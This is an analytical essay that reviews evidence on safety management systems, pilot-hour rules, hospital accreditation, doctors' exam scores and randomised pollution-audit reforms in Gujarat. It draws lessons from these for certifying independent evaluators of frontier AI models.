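Australia made safety management systems compulsory for scheduled airlines in 2009. In 2012 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, published a review of the evidence for them, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012). Thomas searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 qualified. Studies had to report a quantitative measure of safety, though not necessarily accidents, and about half of the 37 measured it only by asking people how safe their workplace was.

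| | Studies of worker injuries and everyday safety | Studies of rare, catastrophic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Used objective measures | 15 | 4 |
| Used only people's own reports | 8 | 10 |

Only three of the 37 studies came from aviation, and two of those concerned catastrophic accidents. In studies that rely on self-reports, an employee who likes the company may rate both its management and its safety highly, so the two will appear related even if management has no effect.

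The four objective studies of catastrophic accidents are the most relevant to airliners, and their results were not encouraging. A European study found that scores on a standard audit of safety management didn't predict worker injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare disasters. A British study of offshore oil and gas was more positive, linking management commitment and attention to workers' health with fewer accidents.

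Thomas writes in his summary that safety management systems "appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries". He is more cautious in his discussion, where he writes that even the most recent research couldn't adequately answer the question, especially for rare disasters. The discussion is the better guide, because most of the favourable objective evidence came from injuries in factories, chemical plants and construction, and the American study is a reason not to assume that this evidence applies to crashes. The same caution applies to the 20 per cent fall in injuries and illnesses that Viswanathan and colleagues later estimated at certified American workplaces.

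According to a 2006 review that Thomas quotes, most practitioners blamed disappointing results on companies' failure to adopt an "effective" system. They may be right, and Boeing would be a good example. But if people call a system effective only when accidents fall, no evidence could count against the claim that effective systems reduce accidents. A fair test would have to define good implementation beforehand, for instance by whether staff receive answers to their reports, and then follow the companies' safety records.

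Thomas also points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. He argues that some parts of a safety management system are also obviously useful without a trial, since a company can't prevent a repeat of an accident without finding out what caused it. This is a good argument for investigating accidents but a weaker one for the system as a whole. As Thomas recognises, organisations limit what they spend on safety, so each added requirement could take time and money from something more useful.

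Several recent ATSB investigations found significant problems with the way airlines had introduced and used safety management systems. ATSB is now documenting the common deficiencies in its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*. The study should help airlines improve their systems, though a list of deficiencies won't show how many accidents the systems prevent.

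### The 1,500-hour rule

Since 2013, first officers at American airlines, the second pilots in the cockpit, have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did. The certificate usually requires 1,500 hours of flying. Before then, a first officer could join an airline with a commercial licence and as little as 250 hours.

The rule was a response to an accident in February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop lost lift and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Federal investigators found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The victims' families campaigned for better-qualified pilots, and Congress passed a law in 2010.

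Both Colgan pilots had flown more than 1,500 hours, so the new minimum would not have excluded either of them. Its supporters could still argue that experience generally improves judgement, and that a crash can expose a weak licensing system even if the details don't all match. But hours measure only how much a pilot has flown. An instructor who spends 1,000 hours circling a small airfield in good weather learns a lot about small aircraft and teaching, but much less about flying a jet through ice with another pilot.

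The FAA accepts 1,000 hours from graduates of approved aviation degrees and 750 from military pilots, reasoning that structured training can replace some of the flying. New candidates for the certificate must also take a course that includes simulator time. If they turn out to be safer, the hours, the course and the examination could each be the reason.

Fatal crashes are too rare to settle the matter. Suppose that airlines had one relevant crash a year before the rule, and that the rule halved the rate. With the formula applied earlier to workplace injuries, a reliable before-and-after comparison would need:

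N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5 ÷ 0.5²

That is about 47 crashes before the rule, and so 47 years of records on each side of it. For a 20 per cent improvement, the figure would be about 353 years. Researchers can instead study more frequent events, such as failed training checks or unstable landing approaches, but they have to show that these events predict crashes.

The safety record after Colgan is weak evidence that the rule worked. No crash involving an American airline killed as many people until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But that period began in 2009, more than four years before the rule took effect, and the 2010 law also led to new limits on pilots' working hours, better training for stalls and the compulsory safety management systems at airlines. The effects of reforms in shipping are also hard to separate, because new standards for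 officers arrived at about the same time as new duties for companies.

Regulators like to require a minimum number of hours because it is easy to check. A future licence for AI evaluators could require, say, three years of testing experience for the same reason. That rule would exclude a brilliant newcomer and admit someone who had spent three years running the same routine tests on chatbots. It might still be better than an examination that nobody had shown to predict good work.

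### Who would be certified by an FAA for AI

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the essay at length. Amodei wants officials to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails to meet high safety standards. A "qualified third party" would test models above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

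Amodei's proposal is stricter than the FAA's system about who does the checking. Its testers would be outsiders, whereas at Boeing over 1,000 company employees act for the regulator. Anthropic's accompanying framework says that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for their income. Copying the American aviation system exactly would lose that independence.

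Frontier AI developers define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations, which Barkett and colleagues compare to the self-certification that investigators criticised after the 737 MAX crashes. They want outside evaluators with their own funding and the power to publish their findings. Their other two case studies are the space shuttle Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They acknowledge that studying disasters can show how organisations drift into failure but not how often it happens. The FAA's system of delegation was also in place during many years in which American airliners became extremely safe.

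The best argument for delegating is that the companies being regulated have the most expertise. This argument persuaded the FAA, and Barkett and colleagues supply much of it themselves. People learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them, so developers' lead in expertise over outsiders grows every year. An outside evaluator would have to recruit from the companies it tests, and a regulator would need its own skilled staff to judge whether that evaluator was competent. If the FAA struggles to keep experienced people after decades of practice, a new AI agency competing with developers' salaries would probably find it harder.

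A government could therefore end up delegating some AI testing to developers' own employees, whatever legislators intended. It would then be wise to approve those employees individually, as the FAA again does, and to set rules for handling their objections. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing and escalate it outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. In 2016 such a rule might have taken the Boeing engineer's concerns beyond the managers responsible for the aircraft, but only a duty to copy in the FAA would have ensured that the regulator saw them.

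## Hospitals: board-certified doctors and accredited institutions

Airliners crash too rarely for researchers to learn much from crashes about the value of a pilot's certificate, but hospitals have far more deaths to study. Records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, show which hospital and doctor treated each patient and whether the patient died. Researchers have used these records to study both accredited hospitals and doctors' examination results.

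American doctors need a licence, which state medical boards grant mainly on the basis of a three-part examination, the USMLE. Hospitals and insurers recognise a further credential, board certification in a specialty. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) examines specialists in internal medicine, usually just after residency, the supervised training that follows medical school. To stay certified, they can take another examination every ten years or, since 2022, answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter for five years (ABIM, 2025).

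To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must pass a state agency's inspection or hold accreditation, which in health care means a certificate for the hospital itself. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80 per cent of that market. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) describes how the two routes differ. Both involve unannounced inspections. State inspectors come every year and mainly check that the hospital has the staff and policies it needs. The Joint Commission's inspectors come every 18 to 36 months. The commission also advises hospitals on how to prepare and often looks at extra measures of quality, but its inspectors still pay more attention to facilities and procedures than to whether patients recover.

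### Accredited hospitals and state-inspected ones

Lam and colleagues used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six operations. Of the 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching status.

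| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a strict reading of the first row. Testing four outcomes makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, so they had divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by four. The result for medical deaths would have passed at 5 per cent but failed at 1.25 per cent. The best estimate is still four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals, though accreditation may not be the cause. Patients rated the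 accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars against 3.4, but only about 30 per cent of them answered the survey.

The Joint Commission's supporters objected to the comparison. The American College of Surgeons column *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) points out that 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large teaching hospitals get the sickest patients, and billing records don't show how severe an illness is. Four of the six operations are also rare in small hospitals, so the surgical result depended almost entirely on hip replacements.

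This criticism is fair, because no statistical adjustment can make up for the absence of state-inspected teaching hospitals. But the sample also included 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and comparing only those would avoid much of the problem. There is also likely a bias in the other direction, because accreditation costs money. Richer hospitals may be more likely to seek it, and they might have lower death rates anyway.

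The column also claims 12,000 fewer deaths among patients at accredited hospitals. This figure is simply 0.4 per cent of 3 million patients, and accreditation may not have caused the whole gap.

All of these hospitals also had outside inspections, so Lam and colleagues could test whether private accreditation works better than government inspection, but not what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

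Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five did not. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes in South Korea fell after hospitals gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so fixed differences between hospitals cannot explain the fall, but treatment may have been improving anyway. A controlled evaluation, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant improvement overall and a possible rise in deaths, perhaps because accredited hospitals began receiving sicker patients.

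The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those with other accreditors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares Joint Commission hospitals with those accredited by DNV on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 tests at the usual significance threshold, about one such difference would be expected by chance.

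### The week the inspectors come

In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes research at Harvard by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague on what happens during Joint Commission inspections. They took Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared each inspection week with the three weeks before and three weeks after it. The visits were unannounced, so patients admitted during inspections should have been similar to those admitted in the surrounding weeks, and the records confirmed that they were.

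Thirty-day mortality was 7.03 per cent for patients admitted in inspection weeks and 7.21 per cent for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). This is a relative fall of less than 2 per cent, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. Barnett's team also repeated the comparison 1,000 times with randomly assigned inspection dates. The real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes found with random dates, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

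The fall was bigger at major teaching hospitals, about 6 per cent. Healthcare Dive reports that keeping up the same vigilance all year at these hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths.

It isn't clear what the staff did differently. More careful handwashing might have reduced infections, but infections didn't fall, and neither did most of the other problems that inspectors look for. Barnett and Jena suspect that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching. The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left.

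If they are right about attention, an inspector sees a hospital performing slightly better than it usually does. The difference in deaths is small, so a terrible hospital probably won't look like a good one. But Joint Commission hospitals don't know the inspection date in advance, whereas a company that knows when its auditor is coming has time to train the people the auditor will interview and tidy up the records, and it can go back to normal the following week. A certificate based on scheduled visits is therefore weaker evidence about an ordinary week than one based on surprise visits. An auditor of an AI developer could reduce the problem by waiting until after arriving to choose which dates' test logs to request.

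The Harvard comparison can't show whether accreditation has a lasting benefit. If preparing for inspections made a hospital 5 per cent safer all year round, deaths would also be lower in the surrounding weeks, so the comparison would not show the improvement.

### Examination scores and supervisors' ratings

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients in hospital. They had finished training between 2016 and 2018, and treated Medicare patients in 455,120 hospital stays. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so that working at a well-equipped hospital wouldn't make a doctor look better.

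Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on ABIM's examination were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0 per cent). The average death rate was 3.5 per cent, so the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients of the top-scoring doctors were also 9.3 per cent less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

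Supervisors had also given these doctors milestone ratings during residency, but the ratings didn't predict deaths or readmissions. The death rate was 2.7 per cent higher among patients of highly rated doctors than among patients of low-rated ones, but the interval runs from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher. Even the rating of medical knowledge, which is what the examination measures, predicted none of the outcomes.

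This is a bit surprising, because supervisors watch residents treat real patients for years, while an examination takes a day. But supervisors may dislike giving low marks to people they work with, and a "high" in one hospital may be a "medium" in another, whereas all candidates sit the same kind of examination. The ratings are still useful. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, doctors with higher ratings for professionalism and communication tended to get better reviews from patients in their first year of independent work. An employer who wants a doctor patients can talk to should probably look at those ratings as well as the examination score.

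ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes one of the researchers, Bruce Landon, as saying that the examination measures knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". The data don't fully support this claim, because doctors who score well may also be more conscientious or have trained at better hospitals, and their patients could benefit from that instead. Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024) notes that some of the researchers, including Gray, work for ABIM, which has an interest in the result.

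### Tests later in a doctor's career

ABIM researchers also matched more than 4,000 hospitalists' first-year scores on the quarterly questions with over 260,000 hospital stays. The top-scoring quarter of doctors had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients within seven days than the bottom quarter, a relative difference of about 8 per cent.

Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* attacks the research because the doctors had volunteered for this form of testing, the researchers could have analysed the data in many other ways, and three of the four researchers worked for ABIM. It also calls such a small difference "pure noise", because specialists and many other factors affect whether a hospital patient survives. That seems too strong, because Gray and colleagues found nearly the same relative difference with another test. But the confidence interval runs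 from 0.5 to 7.7 deaths per 1,000, so the true difference could be tiny.

Sensible Medicine's main criticism is that the patients' outcomes came from the two years before the doctors took the test, so answering the questions can't have improved them. The difference is therefore purely a selection effect, though employers can still use the test results when choosing doctors. The study doesn't show whether the quarterly questions make anyone a better doctor, which is ABIM's best reason for requiring them. Sensible Medicine suggests a randomised trial comparing the tests with ordinary continuing education, which would answer that question.

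Higher quarterly scores weren't associated with fewer readmissions at 30 days, shorter stays or a different number of specialist consultations. For newly trained doctors, the original examination didn't predict 30-day readmissions or length of stay either. ABIM's 2024 announcement mentions earlier, more favourable findings that doctors who scored well on the recertification examination had fewer patients who died, went to emergency departments or received inappropriate opioid prescriptions. *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (Almanac, July 2026) reported that general internists with higher quarterly scores also used low-value services less.

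### A score predicts more than a pass

Patients can find out whether a doctor is certified, but they can't usually see the doctor's score. Certification is much less informative because nearly everyone passes. According to ABIM's *Initial Certification Pass Rates*, 87 per cent of internal medicine candidates passed at the first attempt in 2023, and 98 per cent of candidates for ABIM's certificates eventually pass. Most of the doctors in Gray and colleagues' bottom quarter presumably hold the same certificate as those in the top quarter. Recertification distinguishes between doctors even less, since ABIM says that 98 to 99 per cent of certificates due for reassessment meet the requirement each year.

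Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates never pass and that 4.2 per cent of their patients would die, compared with 3.5 per cent of other doctors' patients. The figures for the doctors who never pass are invented. A patient who insisted on a certified doctor, instead of taking whoever was available, would reduce the risk of death from 3.514 to 3.5 per cent, which would prevent one death in about 7,000 patients. The certificate would accurately exclude appreciably worse doctors, but there would be too few of them for it to help most patients.

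*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) examined licensing exam scores and board certification for 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on the licensing exams, a moderately large step up the ranking, had 6 per cent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Board certification did not significantly predict deaths.

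That result does not prove that certification is worthless. The model estimated about 13 per cent lower odds of death for patients of certified doctors, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no difference, probably because few of the doctors were uncertified. The model also adjusted for the licensing score, which may capture much of the same ability. ABIM says earlier research found fewer deaths among heart attack and heart failure patients whose doctors were certified.

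A different pass mark could be more useful. In the research on quarterly questions, doctors in the second and third quarters did almost as well as those in the top quarter, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. If that pattern is real, a pass mark that failed the bottom 25 per cent would capture nearly all of the score's predictive value. It would also put a quarter of hospitalists' certificates at risk, which hospitals short of doctors would not welcome. Publishing the scores instead would give patients the information without removing anyone from work.

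Patients may likewise learn more from an inspector's detailed findings about a hospital than from the fact that it passed. Lam and colleagues cite research on 31 Danish hospitals in which fully accredited hospitals had lower death rates than partially accredited ones. In South Korea, hospitals that met the accreditor's criteria for patient care had fewer deaths than those that didn't.

### The effects side by side

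Brackets in the table show 95 per cent confidence intervals. Some figures without brackets are approximate conversions based on the average death rate among the patients concerned.

| Comparison | Deaths counted | Percentage points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited v state-inspected hospitals | Within 30 days | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) | −4% |
| Inspection weeks v surrounding weeks | Within 30 days | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) | −2% |
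| ABIM examination, top v bottom quarter | Within 30 days | −0.3 | −3.5% (−6.7 to −0.4) |
| ABIM examination, top v bottom quarter | Within 7 days | −0.3 | −8.0% (−13.0 to −3.1) |
| Supervisors' ratings, high v low | Within 7 days | +0.1 | +2.7% (−5.2 to +10.6) |
| Quarterly questions, top v bottom quarter | Within 7 days | −0.41 (−0.77 to −0.05) | −7.8% |
| Licensing score, one standard deviation higher | In hospital | −0.2 | −6% (−11 to −1), in odds |
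| Board-certified v uncertified doctors | In hospital | −0.3 | −13%, in odds, not significant |

Over 30 days, the examination and accreditation are linked to similar differences in deaths, 3.5 per cent for the examination and 4 per cent for accreditation. The examination's 8 per cent figure covers only the first seven days, so it isn't comparable with accreditation's 4 per cent. In percentage points, the examination's difference hardly changes between seven and 30 days, which suggests that whatever distinguishes the better doctors matters mostly in the first week.

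The comparisons also differ in how far apart the two groups are. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of doctors leaves out the middle half, whereas the comparison of accredited and state-inspected hospitals includes them all. The licensing result, 6 per cent per standard deviation of score, also needs converting. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter, so the difference between the quarters is roughly 15 per cent, with a range from about 3 to 26 per cent.

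Self-selection affects each comparison differently. Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, while doctors choose where to work, and good hospitals may attract high scorers. Gray and colleagues addressed this by comparing doctors at the same hospital, but accreditation studies can't do the same because a hospital can't be both accredited and unaccredited at once. The patients also differ. The Pennsylvania data covered adults with five conditions, of whom 2.7 per cent died in hospital, while 10 per cent of Lam and colleagues' medical patients died within a month.

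Abulela and colleagues came closest to studying both levels at once. They attributed about 12 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of death to hospitals and 5 per cent to doctors. This supports the argument that the organisation matters more than the individual, but only weakly, because the 12 per cent was calculated before adjusting for the fact that some hospitals admit older and sicker people. The only hospital characteristic in their model was the number of patients, so they couldn't compare how well a doctor's score and a hospital's accreditation predict deaths. Adding accreditation status to the same data would be an easy way to make that comparison.

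### Why examinations can predict performance in medicine

Doctors treat many similar patients. The average hospitalist in Gray and colleagues' research had about 66 hospital stays, and two or three of those patients would have died within a week. That is too few deaths to judge a single doctor, so the pattern appears only across thousands of doctors. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 3.5 to 3.2 per cent takes roughly 65,000 patients in each group, by the formula used earlier for the planted-flaw trial, and more after allowing for patients who share a doctor.

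An AI evaluator who tests frontier models might finish ten projects in a year, and each might be different. Even a thousand evaluators would take years to produce comparable numbers. Some AI testing is more repetitive, such as making thousands of attempts to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, and a credential for that work would be easier to check. For less repetitive testing, researchers would have to create the cases themselves, as in the planted-flaw trial.

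A patient's death is also prompt and hard to hide. Medicare's records don't depend on the doctor's willingness to admit a mistake, and they connect each patient to a doctor. A flaw that an AI evaluator misses may surface a year later, in a version of the model the evaluator never saw, or it may never surface. The developer often decides whether to tell anyone. An outsider who heard about the flaw would still need to know who had tested the model, how long they had been given and what the developer had done with their report. Illinois's requirement to name everyone who worked on an audit would help identify the testers.

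Medical knowledge changes slowly enough that an exam stays relevant for a while. Most of what a doctor knew about pneumonia in 2016 was still true over the next three years, the period for which Gray and colleagues counted deaths. ABIM nevertheless considers ten years long enough to require another test. AI evaluation changes much faster, so a certificate that never expires, like OffSec's OSAI, will cover less of the job each year.

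ABIM's quarterly questions would suit AI evaluators better than a single examination, because the issuer could add questions about new models every three months. Written questions can simulate much of a hospitalist's job fairly well, because it involves recognising a known illness and choosing a known treatment. They would be less suited to testing whether an evaluator can find a danger that nobody has described yet, since there is no established answer to recall.

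## Environmental and financial auditors: credentials, payment and checks on the work

Medicare's records show what happened to a doctor's patients, but nobody normally repeats an audit to check whether the report was right. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists studied auditors who measured pollution at factories and already held official certificates. The economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, and sent other people to re-measure a sample of their readings.

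### Certified auditors, false readings

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant hired and paid.

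The rules for auditors were fairly strict on paper. Audit firms worked in teams of four, whose members had degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified the teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

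The audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

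Duflo and colleagues had technical staff from engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants. Auditors working under the ordinary system had reported only 7 per cent of readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, above the legal limit, compared with 59 per cent in the second measurements. The auditors had also reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the second measurements. They overstated pollution at some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than taking a sample.

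### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
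- College staff re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the second measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, college staff re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under both systems. The approximate percentages below combine the study's estimates for all the air and water pollutants.

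| Readings within the legal limit | According to the auditor | According to the second measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Around 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure, and those that did file may have been unrepresentative. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the reduction was 19 percentage points instead of 23. Some auditors also continued to report falsely. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the second measurement.

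Certification can't explain the difference, because auditors under both systems had the same certificates. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Across the two years, firms working under both reported a share of compliant readings 18 percentage points lower at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

This comparison is between firms, not individuals. A firm with several teams might have sent its most careful people wherever it expected a check, though that would still be a response to the check. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports directly with the second measurements, the result was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

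### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network to which all four economists belong. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

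The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties are a good explanation for why this share rose so little when emissions fell. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced closure warnings or disconnection from electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore most threatened the dirtiest plants, which could cut their emissions a great deal and still be over the limit.

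A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the estimated difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive.

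### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants receive a central payment for audits but still choose the auditor, they can look for a lenient one. If someone re-measures the pollution but plants hire the auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment helps little when the fee is too low to pay for samples. If the only change is a higher fee, the auditor may keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

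The evidence for the separate effects of two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, just as the accuracy bonuses began. The bonuses are a plausible cause, but the researchers had also shown auditors their first-year accuracy scores, and some auditors may have responded to those.

The other evidence comes from late in the experiment, when college staff made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors had never faced such checks there. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked then reported more accurately at other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. If it is right, checking auditors' work can help even when clients still choose and pay them. This matters because regulators often find it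 easier to add inspections than to change who pays.

### Random assignment becomes policy

Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 so that software assigns auditors at random and neither the plant nor the regulator can pick one. The new guidelines also require checks on the accuracy of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed.

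Under Gujarat's system, therefore, the audited company still paid the auditor but could no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. In the experiment, a central pool paid the auditors, so the 80 per cent reduction may not carry over. The original result also covers only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-measuring could eventually begin colluding with the auditors.

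In August 2025, India's national government issued rules for assigning auditors at random, certifying individuals and registering firms. Individuals must be certified by a designated agency, which also runs examinations. A firm can register if it has at least two certified auditors. If an auditor's findings conflict with a government official's, the official's report prevails, subject to written reasons and senior approval.

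Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, objects that the rules give private audits only advisory force, so a company might pay for a certified audit and then have an official overrule it. It also criticises the rules for not requiring the audits to be published. An official's review of an audit is more useful if the official has re-measured the pollution than if they have only read the file. The system is too new to have produced results. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would certify the auditors.

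### Three layers of control over company auditors

American financial auditing has had personal credentials, controls on firms and outside inspection for much longer.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Public Accountant (CPA) licence | State accountancy boards | An individual's knowledge, including ethics in most states, and continuing education |
| Registration | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | A firm's permission to audit public companies, which brings a duty to maintain quality controls |
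| Inspection | The PCAOB | A selection of the firm's audits, and its quality controls |

Congress created the PCAOB, a private non-profit body, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It can inspect, investigate and fine audit firms. Its standards require a firm to have a system that gives reasonable assurance that its staff act with integrity and that it assigns work to people with the right training. The checks on firms therefore depend partly on the credentials of individuals, since a firm can't meet that standard without competent accountants.

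PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's files and question the people who did the audit, whereas in Gujarat the college staff took a new sample from the chimney. A file review, like NCSC's sampling of penetration test reports, is less likely than a new sample to reveal what the auditor missed.

The company under audit still pays its auditor. When Congress was considering the 2002 law, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically. Congress instead limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. This reduces one conflict of interest, but the auditor still wants to be rehired.

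Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, often collect their fees from those borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with leniency towards paying clients, though the two agencies may also have differed in other ways.

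### Cheating on the ethics exam

In June 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay a $100 million penalty, the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 49 of the firm's audit staff had sent or received answer keys to CPA ethics exams between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more had cheated on the continuing education courses that accountants must pass to keep their licences, including courses on ethics and on judging whether a client's accounts were fairly presented.

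Earlier, from 2012 to 2015, over 200 EY audit staff had exploited a fault in the firm's testing software, which could pass someone who had answered only one question correctly. EY disciplined them and added warnings to the tests. After learning in 2016 that people in its Denver office were sharing answers, and in 2017 that two employees had cheated on an ethics exam, it issued more warnings but did not add any controls to detect cheating.

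In June 2019 the SEC fined another large audit firm, KPMG, $50 million for misconduct that included cheating on internal exams. The head of EY's American firm sent staff a message about the case, telling them that sharing answers was highly unethical. Another 91 audit staff requested, used or shared answer keys after that message.

Many of those who cheated told EY's investigators that they knew it was wrong but had too much work, or had failed the test several times. Colleagues who knew often kept quiet to avoid getting anyone into trouble. Some said they hadn't realised that sharing answers was cheating, which is hard to believe after so many warnings.

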